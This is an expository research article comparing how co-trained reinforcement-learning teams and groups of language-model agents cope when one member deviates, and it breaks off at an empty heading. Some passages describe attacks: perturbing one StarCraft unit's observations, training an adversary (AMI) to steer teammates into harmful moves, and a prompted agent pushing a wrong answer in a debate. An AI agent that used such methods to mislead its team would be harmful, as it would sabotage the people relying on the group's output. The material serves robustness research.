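# Does the fragility of co-trained agent teams carry over to groups of language-model agents?

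## Two kinds of agent team and the question of transfer

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs, called agents, that act in a shared environment. If all the agents pursue one goal, the group is a team. There are currently two main ways to build one. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the agents train on a task together, often over millions of steps, and each adjusts its behaviour to raise the team's score. This produces a co-trained team. The other way is to give each of several language models a role and have them exchange messages in ordinary language. These models learned from text and have usually never trained on the task together.

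Co-trained teams are known to do very well with the partners they trained with but fail badly when one of those partners stops behaving as the others have learned to expect. In the video game StarCraft II, for example, a single hostile member can make a team lose when it would otherwise win. Language-model agents differ from these teams in several of the respects that seem to cause the problem, so it is far from clear that the weakness carries over. They may cope better with a member that goes wrong, since they never came to rely on one particular partner, or worse, since they read what that member writes and may believe it.

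### A team that trains together

The card game Hanabi is a good small example of what a co-trained team has to learn. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the team tries to lay out the cards of each of five colours in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that points out all cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. Each hint uses up one of a limited supply. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives.

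Researchers describe such tasks as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the definition that Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, gives, it has the following parts: a set of agents; a set of states $s$ (in Hanabi, the deck and all the hands); a set of actions for each agent; a probability $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ for each next state, given the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ of all agents; a reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ that the whole team receives in common; and private observations for each agent, again with their probabilities. Agent $i$ chooses its actions from its own history $h_i$ of observations and actions, through a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. The team looks for the joint policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return

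$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

Because all the agents share the same reward, the model cannot represent a member that wants the team to fail. The private observations make the problem hard. The computation needed to find the best joint policy exactly grows roughly doubly exponentially in the worst case, so researchers settle for policies that the agents learn by trial and error.

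Most of them use centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE), which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a design principle that many algorithms share.

1. The agents play whole episodes in a simulator, each choosing actions from its own history.
2. The training program records everything: all observations, all actions, the common reward and often the true state, which the agents themselves cannot see.
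3. From this full record it estimates how good the joint behaviour was, and it changes each agent's neural network so that actions which helped the team become more likely.
4. After training, the developers drop whatever part of the system needed the full record. Each agent now acts on its own observations alone.

QMIX and MAPPO are the two standard algorithms of this type. For QMIX, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, gave each agent a network that assigns a value $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ to every action open to it. A second network, the mixing network, combines these values into one estimate for the team, $Q_{tot}$, with the help of the true state. Training shrinks the squared difference between $Q_{tot}$ and a target: the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next joint action. The mixing network has only non-negative weights, which guarantees

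$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

In QMIX, a rise in one agent's value can therefore never lower the team's. If every agent picks its own highest-valued action, the team gets the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$ without needing the mixing network. However, QMIX cannot exactly represent the team's value in tasks where an agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same moment.

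MAPPO works on the policies directly. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, took proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for single agents, and gave it a value function that predicts the team's return from global information. If the team does better than predicted, the advantage $A$ is positive and training makes the actions just taken more likely; if it does worse, less likely. With $\rho$ for the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, each agent maximizes

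$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

which removes the incentive to change the policy much in a single update. The value function serves only in training. In two-player Hanabi, MAPPO teams averaged 23.89 points out of 25.

In both algorithms, an agent learns which actions score well with its particular partners, and nothing in $J(\pi)$ rewards it for doing well with anyone else. Agents can therefore come to rely on conventions, which are arbitrary ways of acting or signalling that work only as long as the partners share them. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and earn a point only if they choose the same one. Agents that train together soon settle on a lever and always score, but agents paired from separate training runs have usually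 settled on different levers and mostly get nothing. If one of the levers earns 0.9 points instead of 1, it is the sensible choice for two strangers because it is the only one that stands out, but training for the highest team score steers agents away from it.

The standard test compares self-play, in which agents meet the partners they trained with, and cross-play, in which they meet partners from elsewhere. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the self-play score of a joint policy as $J(\pi)$ and the cross-play score of two joint policies, for a game with two roles, as the average over both ways of mixing them:

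$$XP(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(J(\pi_1^1, \pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1, \pi_1^2)\big).$$

A large gap between self-play and cross-play scores is a sign of arbitrary conventions. Hu and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with a strong method of the time and measured 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one pair, an agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard the first card", and its partner took the same hint to mean "play the second card".

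The gap depends on how the agents train, however. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours separately for each agent during training, which made it much harder to base a convention on a particular colour, the cross-play score rose to 15.32 and the self-play score barely changed. Adding a training task, predicting whether a card is playable, raised the cross-play score to 22.07. Joint training therefore makes arbitrary conventions likely but not inevitable. Cross-play also tests agents only with unfamiliar partners that cooperate, so a team that does well in it may still fail when one member works against it.

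### A team that talks

The second kind of team is a group of language-model agents, such as five agents working on one school mathematics problem. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as receiving a description of the task, a description of its role and the history so far, all as text. The agent returns an action, which may be a message, an answer or a command to a tool. Its weights don't change during the task, so whatever it learns about its partners has to be in its input text.

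Debate, in which agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, is a much-studied form of such teamwork. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies with 151 distinct designs. Agents communicated in natural language in 99.3% of the designs, and 86.1% passed messages on word for word. In 94.7%, an agent's memory covered only the current debate, and just 2.0% used the results of debates to update the models' weights. The typical group therefore lacks the joint training that defines a co-trained team. Its members may not be strangers, though, because 81.5% of the designs used the same underlying model for all agents.

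The group can turn its members' text into one answer in several ways. If three of the five agents answer 48 and two answer 36, a majority vote on these first answers gives 48. In a debate, every agent reads the other answers, usually with the reasoning behind them, and then answers again. The group votes after a fixed number of rounds or, in the version that *ARLArena* (2026) describes, stops as soon as more than half agree. In a third arrangement, a central agent called an orchestrator collects what the others produce and writes the joint answer. Voting rules also vary, and *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) covers ranked voting, approval voting and a scheme in which each agent spreads up to 25 points over the answers.

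*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared these arrangements on seven sets of questions, using groups of five agents. With a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy and a plain vote reached 76.9%. Debate reached 73.8% with two rounds and 70.5% with five, while two rounds with a central agent reached only 65.5%. With a second small model, the vote again did better than debate, and debate did better than the central agent. Most of the benefit of a group therefore came from counting independent answers, and conversation added little or reduced accuracy.

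How a group is arranged determines how much influence a bad member has. In a five-member vote without discussion, a bad member controls only its own vote. In a debate, it can also change the other four votes. If the bad member is the orchestrator, it controls the answer outright.

### The deviant member and what it costs

A deviant member is one that, for whatever reason, does not act as the team's task requires. Studies test deviant members of three strengths. A faulty member breaks down, makes errors or acts at random, but does not aim to harm the team. A prompted adversary is a language-model agent that is told to mislead or obstruct and does so with the abilities it already has. A trained adversary has a policy that an attacker has optimized against the team, or against a model of the team, so it can find weaknesses that nobody would have thought to put into a prompt.

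Agents in co-trained teams usually take no instructions in words, so researchers test these teams with faults and optimized attacks. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) disturbed agents' actions at three levels of severity: random behaviour, a greedy policy that sought the worst outcome at each step, and a policy that had learned to do harm. When they disturbed a single agent, they gave the altered behaviour a weight of 0.2 and the agent's normal policy 0.8, so even in the harshest of these tests the agent was only partly deviant. Across more than 82,000 experiments, they also found that robustness does not generalize well. Policies that withstood noise in all agents' actions could fail when one agent's observations were noisy. A comparison of the two kinds of team therefore needs comparable deviants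 in both. If a trained adversary greatly reduces a co-trained team's performance and a prompted one only slightly reduces a language-model group's, the difference between the attackers may explain the whole gap.

The size of a loss needs the same care. Take a team with invented scores: 90 when all members work, 70 when one member sits idle, and 30 when that member is hostile. The hostile member costs the team 60 points, but 20 of them would also be gone if it merely did nothing. These 20 points are the lost contribution, and the other 40 are further damage:

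$$\underbrace{90 - 30}_{\text{total loss}} = \underbrace{90 - 70}_{\text{lost contribution}} + \underbrace{70 - 30}_{\text{further damage}}.$$

A study that reports only the 90 and the 30 leaves open how much of the loss comes from having one worker fewer.

Further damage has two sources. Part of it comes from the deviant's own acts, such as throwing away the team's lives in Hanabi or deleting a file that a group of programming agents needs. The rest comes from teammates changing their behaviour in response to the deviant, and only this part bears on credulity. An extra run in which the hostile member acts as before, but its messages don't reach the others, can help to separate the two. If the invented team scored 55 in such a run, 15 of the 40 points would come from the member's own acts and 25 from what it told its teammates.

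The separation is less clean in a co-trained team because an action is often also a signal, as a Hanabi hint is, so blocking the action also blocks the signal. In the idle run, the other agents have a partner that does nothing, which they never encountered in training. Some of the loss attributed to the partner's missing contribution may therefore come from the others responding poorly to unfamiliar behavior. Where the task allows it, training a new team with one fewer member would show how much.

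### Two hypotheses

Groups of language-model agents may be less fragile than co-trained teams because their members have not spent millions of steps adapting to one partner. They should therefore have fewer private conventions that a partner that behaves differently could break. They also read the task afresh each time, and when a teammate falls silent or writes nonsense, they can notice it in the text and divide the work differently. If this hypothesis is right, a faulty member should reduce the group's performance by little more than its own lost contribution. The main doubt concerns groups built from copies of one model. The copies may share habits that work like conventions even though no one trained them as a team, and in that case an agent built on another model could break those conventions.

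On the opposing view, a deviant can exploit the same openness that makes discussion useful, since a group gains from discussion only if its members sometimes change their minds because of what others write. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) notes that debating agents can converge on a wrong answer under social pressure. In a simple model by Choi and colleagues, each agent treats every answer it reads as one more piece of evidence and adds it to what it already has. If all the agents are honest, their expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. But suppose one of five agents repeats the same wrong answer and ignores the others. If the other four start with a belief of 0.80 in the right answer, held with the weight of five observed answers, their expected belief falls to 0.72 after one round, 0.67 after two and 0.64 after three. Real language models need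 not behave like this. A capable one may check the argument, find the mistake and give the deviant no weight, so testing the second hypothesis requires measuring how much agents actually defer.

The two hypotheses can both be true, because they concern different parts of the loss. A language-model group might cope well with a partner that would confuse a co-trained team, but still perform badly with one that argues well for a wrong answer. Agents that don't use language can also be misled. A Hanabi agent that has learned to read a certain hint as "play the second card" will play that card when a hostile partner gives the hint at the wrong moment, even though the hint is true.

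## Why co-trained teams fail when one member deviates

Each member of a co-trained team learns to act well with its particular partners, on the assumption that they will behave as they did in training. The value estimates that guide this learning also depend on those partners continuing to act well. Developers freeze the policies when training ends, so the agents cannot learn from a partner's strange behaviour. A deviant member then leads the others into situations that rarely or never came up in training, where their learned actions may be useless or harmful.

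It is hard to say how much of a team's loss comes from the other members responding poorly to the deviation, because a team that loses one member's work will often do badly even if the rest respond as well as they can.

### How partners become part of the task

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) used MADDPG, another CTDE algorithm, to train three agents to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. Every agent could see all the landmarks and both of its partners, so it had enough information to find the free landmark. However, the agents settled on a fixed division of labour. In one training run, the third agent took the third landmark in 99% of the successful episodes, and the first two agents divided the other landmarks between them.

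The researchers then replaced two of the agents with simple programs that each went straight to one landmark. When the remaining landmark was the one the third agent usually went to, the team covered all three in 78% of episodes, compared with 48% for the original team of three trained agents. When it was one of the other two landmarks, the success rate was 5% or 2%, depending on the landmark.

These replacement partners did exactly what the task required. The failures came from an agent that could hardly go anywhere but its usual place, not from a hostile or idle partner. When Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the order of the agents in every training episode, so that no agent could count on a particular partner's habits, the agents did about equally well with both kinds of partner.

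Agents can become dependent on each other without centralized training, too. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) took pairs of agents that had learned independently, each treating the other as part of its surroundings, and swapped partners between training runs. In a small laser-tag game, agents lost an average of 34.2% of their reward when paired with a partner from another run, even though both runs had used identical settings. The paper also found no loss in two other games, presumably because they did not require coordination. CTDE is therefore not the source of the problem, but it does not prevent it by itself.

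### What the value estimates assume

What an agent learns about an action $a_i$ is, in effect, an estimate of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\big[\,G \mid h_i, a_i\,\big],$$

where $G$ is the discounted return from that moment on and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of the agent's training partners. If the partners change, the true value of the action changes, but the agent's estimate does not.

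In an invented example, an agent earns 10 points for advancing on the enemy if its partner advances too and loses 5 points if the partner holds back. Holding back earns the agent 2 points either way. If the partner advanced in 99% of the training episodes, the agent will value advancing at 9.85 points and will always advance. If the partner then starts to hold back, the agent will keep advancing and lose 5 points each time.

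QMIX's training target estimates the team's future reward on the assumption that every member chooses its best action from the next step on. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such estimates do not accurately predict the team's reward when a member misbehaves.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, placed two agents on a ten-by-ten grid with two buttons and gave them 20 steps to touch both. The team lost a point for each step and gained five for each button. After training with QMIX, each agent took the shortest path to the nearer button, which is the best plan when both agents work. The researchers then made one agent stand still for the whole episode. The other touched its own button as usual, then wandered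 until time ran out.

A plausible explanation is that nothing in training had taught the first agent to touch both buttons itself. Its partner had always been about to touch the second button, so what the first agent did in the meantime made little difference to the score. The agent also saw only its own location and couldn't tell that its partner had broken down, but the task could be done without that information. A second pair of agents, which had met crashed partners during training, saw no more than the first pair, and its working agent touched both buttons.

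One agent could finish the button task alone, and the team failed only because the working agent had learned to leave half of the job to its partner. The whole loss still counts as lost contribution by definition, because the deviating agent merely did nothing.

Once the policies are frozen, the agents cannot correct such habits. Many of them remember the current episode and could in principle use that memory to notice a partner behaving oddly, but training rewards this only if it includes odd partners. Freezing also makes an attacker's work easier. If the other members never change, they are part of the environment, and finding the most harmful way for one member to behave becomes an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

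### How much of a defeat is a missing unit?

Lin and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to study attacks on co-trained teams. From the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard set of small StarCraft II fights, they used a battle in which two Stalkers and three Zealots face an equal force. The team was trained with QMIX, and the attacker could alter what one Stalker observed.

To attack the team, the researchers first trained an adversarial policy to find the action by this Stalker that would hurt the team most in each situation. They then made small changes to the Stalker's observations so that its own network would choose that action. Each observation consisted of 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the changes added up to 8.3 on average. The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%.

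A comparison in the same study changes the meaning of these figures, which are often taken as a measure of how fragile cooperation is. The researchers also controlled the Stalker's actions directly in several ways, playing 500 games with each method.

| How the Stalker chose its actions | Average team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trained policy | 20.00 | 99.80% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.40% |
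| Lowest team value according to QMIX | 10.58 | 1.41% |
| Lowest value according to its own network | 10.52 | 1.00% |
| Policy trained to minimize the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

Random actions alone lowered the team's reward by 8.90 points, 84% of the loss that the trained adversary caused. They also reduced the win rate to 3.4%, so a cleverer attack could hardly lower it further. Choosing the action with the lowest team value according to QMIX did only slightly more harm than choosing at random. This fits the view that the joint value estimate poorly predicts what happens when a member misbehaves.

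A unit that moves at random may get in its teammates' way, so random play differs from having a unit missing. The two rows below it come closer to a missing unit. In those games, the Stalker walked out of the enemy's sight and hid there, still alive after the rest of its team had died. When it chose the actions its own network valued lowest, the team lost 9.48 points, or 89% of the loss caused by the trained adversary. The trained adversary also hid at first, but it approached the enemy once its team was almost beaten, and at times it lured some of its teammates. The team lost little more than one further point from this extra activity.

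Most of the collapse may therefore come from losing one unit's contribution. In an even battle, one unit can decide the result. *StarCraft+* (2025), a benchmark in which two learning teams fight each other, reports that the best algorithm tested, with five marines, could not beat the worst, with six. Lin and colleagues' team fought the game's built-in opponent, against which losing a unit may matter less. Researchers do train teams to fight one unit short from the start, so a team trained to fight four against five might have won some of these games. Lin and colleagues did not train such a team, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the four healthy units responding badly.

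Zhao and colleagues reduced this difficulty by designing two battles in which the trained team was strong enough to spare a member. In one, eight marines fought five Zealots. Marines can shoot from a distance but have half a Zealot's health, so they do best by taking turns drawing the enemy and firing. When one marine began to act at random, a healthy marine stopped acting sensibly too. In the other battle, eight Stalkers had learned only to attack without pause, which was enough to win when all eight were working. With some out of action, the rest needed to split up and lead the enemy Zealots away, but they kept attacking as before. Zhao and colleagues describe these as observations from individual games, so they don't establish how often healthy members respond badly.

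### An adversary that steers its teammates

A hiding Stalker harms its team mainly by its absence. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) set out to train an adversary that does more, by making its teammates play badly. Their method, AMI, takes over one team member and does not tamper with the others' observations. The attack is black-box, meaning the attacker does not know the victims' network designs, weights or rewards. The adversary can use the full state of the game during training, but once deployed it acts only on its own observations.

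To steer its teammates, the adversary needs a measure of its influence on them. An obvious candidate is mutual information, which expresses how closely the adversary's action $a^{\alpha}$ is tied to a victim's next action $a^{\nu}$. For a given state of the game and given current actions of the victims,

$$I(a^{\alpha}; a^{\nu}) = H(a^{\nu}) - H(a^{\nu} \mid a^{\alpha}),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trouble is that influence in either direction raises this number. An adversary that learns to follow a teammate around will act in a way that predicts the teammate's next move very well, although the teammate would have made the same move anyway. Because the victims' policies are frozen and the adversary's is not, adapting to them is the easy way to a high score, and it does them no harm.

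AMI therefore drops the second term, which rewards this kind of adaptation. What remains, $H(a^{\nu})$, is high when the victim's next action is hard to predict. But confusing a teammate is not necessarily the best way to make the team lose, so the method replaces unpredictability with a target. A second learning agent, which the researchers call the targeted adversarial oracle, proposes an action for each victim and learns by trial and error which proposals hurt the team most. The adversary then receives the reward

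$$r^{\mathrm{AMI}} = r^{\alpha} + \lambda \sum_i d(\hat{p}_i, a^{\tau}_i).$$

Here $r^{\alpha}$ rewards harm to the team, $\hat{p}_i$ is a prediction of what victim $i$ will do next, averaged over the adversary's possible actions, and $a^{\tau}_i$ is the oracle's target action for that victim. The function $d$ grows as $\hat{p}_i$ gets closer to $a^{\tau}_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on this influence. The prediction comes from a network trained on the victims' observed behavior. The oracle is needed only during training.

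The researchers tested AMI on teams trained with MAPPO, in six StarCraft battles and six tasks in which several agents control the joints of one simulated robot. AMI did more harm than four competing attacks in 10 of the 12 tasks. Restoring the dropped term weakened the attack, and in one robot task it then did less harm than a simple adversary with no influence term. Separating one-way influence from mutual adaptation therefore seems to matter in practice.

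The victims' behaviour is more informative than the ranking. In a battle of ten marines against eleven, every marine except the adversary was still trying to win, but the adversary caused some of them to detour north. The team split into two groups, and the first to arrive faced the whole enemy force alone. The marines also spread their shots over many targets instead of all shooting at one enemy until it died, as they normally do, so the enemy lost few units and kept most of its firepower.

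Li and colleagues also tried AMI on ten small wheeled robots whose task was to gather in one place. They trained the policies in simulation, froze them and ran each attack ten times on the real robots. Under the competing attacks, the adversary drove away and the other nine gathered as usual, but under AMI one of the nine went with the adversary. The spread of the robots, which was the adversary's reward, was significantly greater under AMI than under every other attack.

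The robot experiment separates the two kinds of loss fairly cleanly. An adversary that drives away removes only itself from the group. The robot that followed it is further damage, caused by a change in a teammate's behaviour, though this was only one robot in nine. For the simulated tasks, the study compares AMI with other attacks but not with an idle member, so it doesn't measure the lost contribution. But all the attacks took over the same single agent, so if the weaker ones did at least as much harm as an idle member would, the extra harm AMI did is also further damage.

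### Good teamwork does not guarantee robustness

If fragility comes from adapting closely to well-behaved partners, then training a team to work together better may not protect it. Li and colleagues addressed this in 82,620 experiments on robustness and resilience. They trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO, on 18 tasks involving robot hands, groups of quadcopters, traffic lights and power grids. They varied one training setting at a time, which gave 34 versions per task, and exposed each version to 13 kinds of disturbance.

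Under mild disturbances, the teams that worked together best were also the most robust. This relation weakened as disturbances destroyed more performance (a correlation of 0.85 across the kinds of disturbance). A team's score in normal operation therefore predicts fairly well whether it will cope with a little noise, but poorly whether it will cope with a serious fault.

Robustness to small disturbances of all agents also carried over poorly to a larger disturbance of just one. Li and colleagues think this explains an earlier result in which agents trained with M3DDPG, a robust training method, failed when a single member deviated strongly. Adding a little noise to every agent is easier than building a convincing deviant, but the results may not predict how the team handles a deviant member.

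Two further results fit the idea that agents fail in situations they have not met. MADDPG teams withstood disturbed actions better than the others, which the researchers attribute to the random noise that MADDPG adds to actions throughout training, so its agents never get used to partners that act perfectly. The researchers also restarted episodes from states that a disturbance had produced, then let them run undisturbed. Some policies that held up well under constant noise could not recover from these states, often because they had seen few like them in training.

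Parameter sharing, in which all agents use one network, is common in MAPPO and saves training data. In these experiments it lowered both cooperation and robustness on average. One reason is that a shared network has trouble learning different roles, such as those of agents at different points in a power grid. Li and colleagues also argue that sharing builds in the assumption that all agents act alike, which makes the policy more vulnerable when some of them are disturbed. Sharing did help where the agents were interchangeable. This exception is relevant to language-model groups, most of which run on a single model.

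### Strangers and enemies

An unfamiliar partner can sharply lower a co-trained agent's score even without being hostile. Luo and Li (2026) show this in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, using Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score by delivering soups. After training with MAPPO, an agent averaged 18.49 points with its own partner and 2.99 points with ten unfamiliar partners. Four of the ten had learned the game by reinforcement learning, four had learned it by imitating demonstrations, and two followed hand-written rules for cooking soup.

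Luo and Li compared MAPPO with Disco103, a learning rule that was itself discovered by machine learning on single-player tasks. Agents trained with Disco103 averaged 9.96 points with the same ten partners, more than three times the average for MAPPO's agents, but only 2.81 with their own partners. Disco103 had therefore produced a weak team whose members did less harm than MAPPO's in teams with strangers.

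In the study, the MAPPO agent scored 11.5 points when paired with the two rule-following cooks, and the Disco103 agent scored 47.2. These two cooks account for nearly all of Disco103's overall average. With the other eight partners, the implied averages are about 0.9 points for MAPPO and 0.6 for Disco103, so the discovered rule no longer has an advantage.

Before training, the network that became the MAPPO agent scored about 63 points with the rule-following cooks. After training, it scored some 52 points less with them. A competent cook can evidently make soup almost alone if its partner mostly stays out of the way. An untrained network is not quite idle, but the comparison suggests that an agent trained to cooperate can, if it has learned the wrong habits, do much more damage than one that contributes almost nothing.

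Luo and Li trace the loss to rigid habits of movement. With the ten unfamiliar partners, MAPPO agents spent 28.1% of the time colliding with their partner or blocking its way, compared with 12.8% for Disco103. Collisions probably don't explain the whole loss. They increased much less with the rule-following cooks, where the score collapsed, than with the partners that had learned by imitation, where the score was close to zero before and after training.

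The result also has limits. Even with the partners they trained with, the MAPPO agents delivered at least one soup in only 46.6% of episodes, so they were far from fully trained. In a navigation task in the same study, where two agents each had to reach a goal, MAPPO agents succeeded about 95% of the time with both familiar and unfamiliar partners. As with the laser-tag agents, how much an unfamiliar partner hurt performance depended on how closely the task required partners to coordinate their actions.

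Research on teamwork with strangers, called ad hoc teamwork, usually assumes that the strangers want to help. In *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) argue that an agent may need to treat an adversary differently from a partner that is merely unskilled. Training with a wide range of helpful partners, or with partners that crash, can make an agent less dependent on one set of habits, but it does not teach the agent when to stop cooperating. The best response to an unfamiliar but honest partner is often to work out its goal and fit in with its plan, but the robot that left its group to join the adversary was responding in the same way.

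## Whether language-model agents share conventions when they first meet

Language models have all learned from large amounts of human text, much of it probably the same, so even agents that have never trained together may bring habits to their first meeting. These habits might match or clash.

An unfamiliar partner can cause trouble by leading an agent into situations it never met in training, or by following a convention that conflicts with the agent's own. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that in Overcooked, where MAPPO agents did so much worse with strangers, most of the drop in performance came from unfamiliar situations. When they started training episodes from situations that mismatched pairs had produced, the gap between self-play and cross-play in one kitchen fell from 104 points to 44. A language model can read a description of a new situation and reason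 about it, so it may largely avoid this problem. A clash of conventions is harder to resolve by reasoning, because often nothing in the situation shows which convention the partner uses.

### A signal with two meanings

Hayler and colleagues tested for such clashes with Cat and Dog, a game for two players who cannot talk to each other. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which it is. Alice moves first and has four options:

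- turn on a light on Bob's side, for free
- leave the light off, also for free
- remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal, at a cost of 5 points
- bail out, which ends the game with 1 point.

Bob then either guesses or opts out for half a point. The pair gains 10 points if he guesses right and loses 10 if he guesses wrong.

Two conventions work perfectly. Light on can mean cat and light off dog, or the other way round. A pair that shares either of them earns 10 points every time, but nothing in the rules favours one over the other. If Bob reads the light as Alice intended with probability $p$, and always guesses, signalling earns on average

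$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10.$$

Removing the wall always earns $10 - 5 = 5$ points, so signalling is better only if $20p - 10 > 5$, or $p > 0.75$. Between strangers with no reason to prefer either convention, $p$ is 0.5 and signalling earns 0 points on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

Once Alice has signalled, the safe 5 points are gone, so Bob does better by guessing than by bailing out if $20p - 10 > 0.5$, or $p > 0.525$. Bob should therefore act on even a slight hunch about what the light means, although Alice should not have used the light if she had only the same hunch.

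The agents were told in their prompts that they would play with independently made partners and should aim for a high score with them. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged that the choice was arbitrary, but to avoid the penalty for removing the wall, it matched the action to the animal named first. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light's natural meaning to be "dog", reasoning that a light is a kind of warning, so the pair lost 10 points.

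Several other models did not use the light as a signal. When Hayler and colleagues put the same situation to each model 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw. Bob learns nothing from such a light, and if he guesses, he will be right half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points in 100 games with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases and averaged 4.50 points with its copy. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played best. They nearly always removed the wall as Alice and bailed out as Bob when they saw only a light.

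Most language-model groups consist of copies of one model, so it matters whether copies can rely on each other. Copies of Gemini 3 Pro could, because the model always used the same code. Another test told the agents that their partner was an identical copy. This should help a model with stable habits, which could then expect $p$ to be close to 1. But GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it only about half the time when they saw a dog. The prompt apparently made the agents more confident that they shared a convention, although it didn't give them one.

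The agents' choices also changed with wording that didn't affect the payoffs. When the options were a red and a blue light instead of on and off, the GPT models removed the wall more often. Qwen3-14B became more likely to bail out as Alice, particularly when the whole game was in German. Co-training fixes a convention in the agents' networks, but a language model's habits can change with the description of the task, so even two copies of the same model may follow different conventions if their prompts differ.

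More reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points with low reasoning effort but 0.86 with high effort, because it more often assumed a shared convention that didn't exist. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but did so in 74% of cases at high effort, and Grok 4.5 rose from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in only 11% of cases, far below the older GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, the score it would get by removing the wall every time, although its predecessor had relied on the light. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) also reports newer models doing worse in another game, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 were significantly worse than older models at some tests of reasoning about what others believe.

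### Programs written for both roles

Hayler and colleagues also had models write their policies as Python programs. Each model wrote a program for Alice and a program for Bob in a single answer. This is a little like joint training, because each program only has to work with the other one in its pair. The self-play score measures how well the two programs work together. For cross-play, they combined Alice's program from one answer with Bob's program from another, written by either the same model or a different one.

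The table shows average scores over five models for Cat and Dog and for two versions of Tiny Hanabi, a game with two cards and three moves. The maximum score in each game is 10 points.

| Game | Safe choice | Halves written together | Separate answers, same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equally good codes | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
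| Tiny Hanabi, one best code | 8 | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |

In Cat and Dog, programs by different models did worse together than if both players had bailed out at once. Pairing programs by the same model helped only sometimes. Programs that Gemini 3 Pro wrote on separate occasions always worked together, but those by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5 points, which means they mostly used opposite codes. Each model had only three such pairs, so its average is rough.

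Many programs relied on the order of the words or values. A common argument was that "cat" comes before "dog" and "on" before "off", so light on should mean cat. Other programs treated off and on as 0 and 1, which puts off first and makes light off mean cat. Alphabetical order is no safer, because it varies across languages. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

The two versions of Tiny Hanabi show when such habits help. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can make move A, B or C. The second player sees this move before choosing. Move B safely earns 8 points, while using A and C to indicate the card can earn 10. In the version with two equally good codes, the models independently chose A for card 1 and C for card 2, following the order of the letters and numbers, and scored well above 8. Classic algorithms for playing with strangers cannot use the names of moves this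 way, so they play B. In the other version, only the reverse code, C for card 1 and A for card 2, always earns 10. Some programs derived this code from the payoffs, but others still followed the alphabet, and the average score fell below that of the safe choice.

Conventions can clash even when agents don't signal to each other. In one task, two agents have to pass each other in a tunnel with a narrow spot in the middle. Claude Opus 4.5's program made the agent heading right wait, while GPT-5.2's program made the agent heading left wait. When the two programs are paired, either both agents wait or both try to enter, depending on which program starts at which end.

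### What the models have in common

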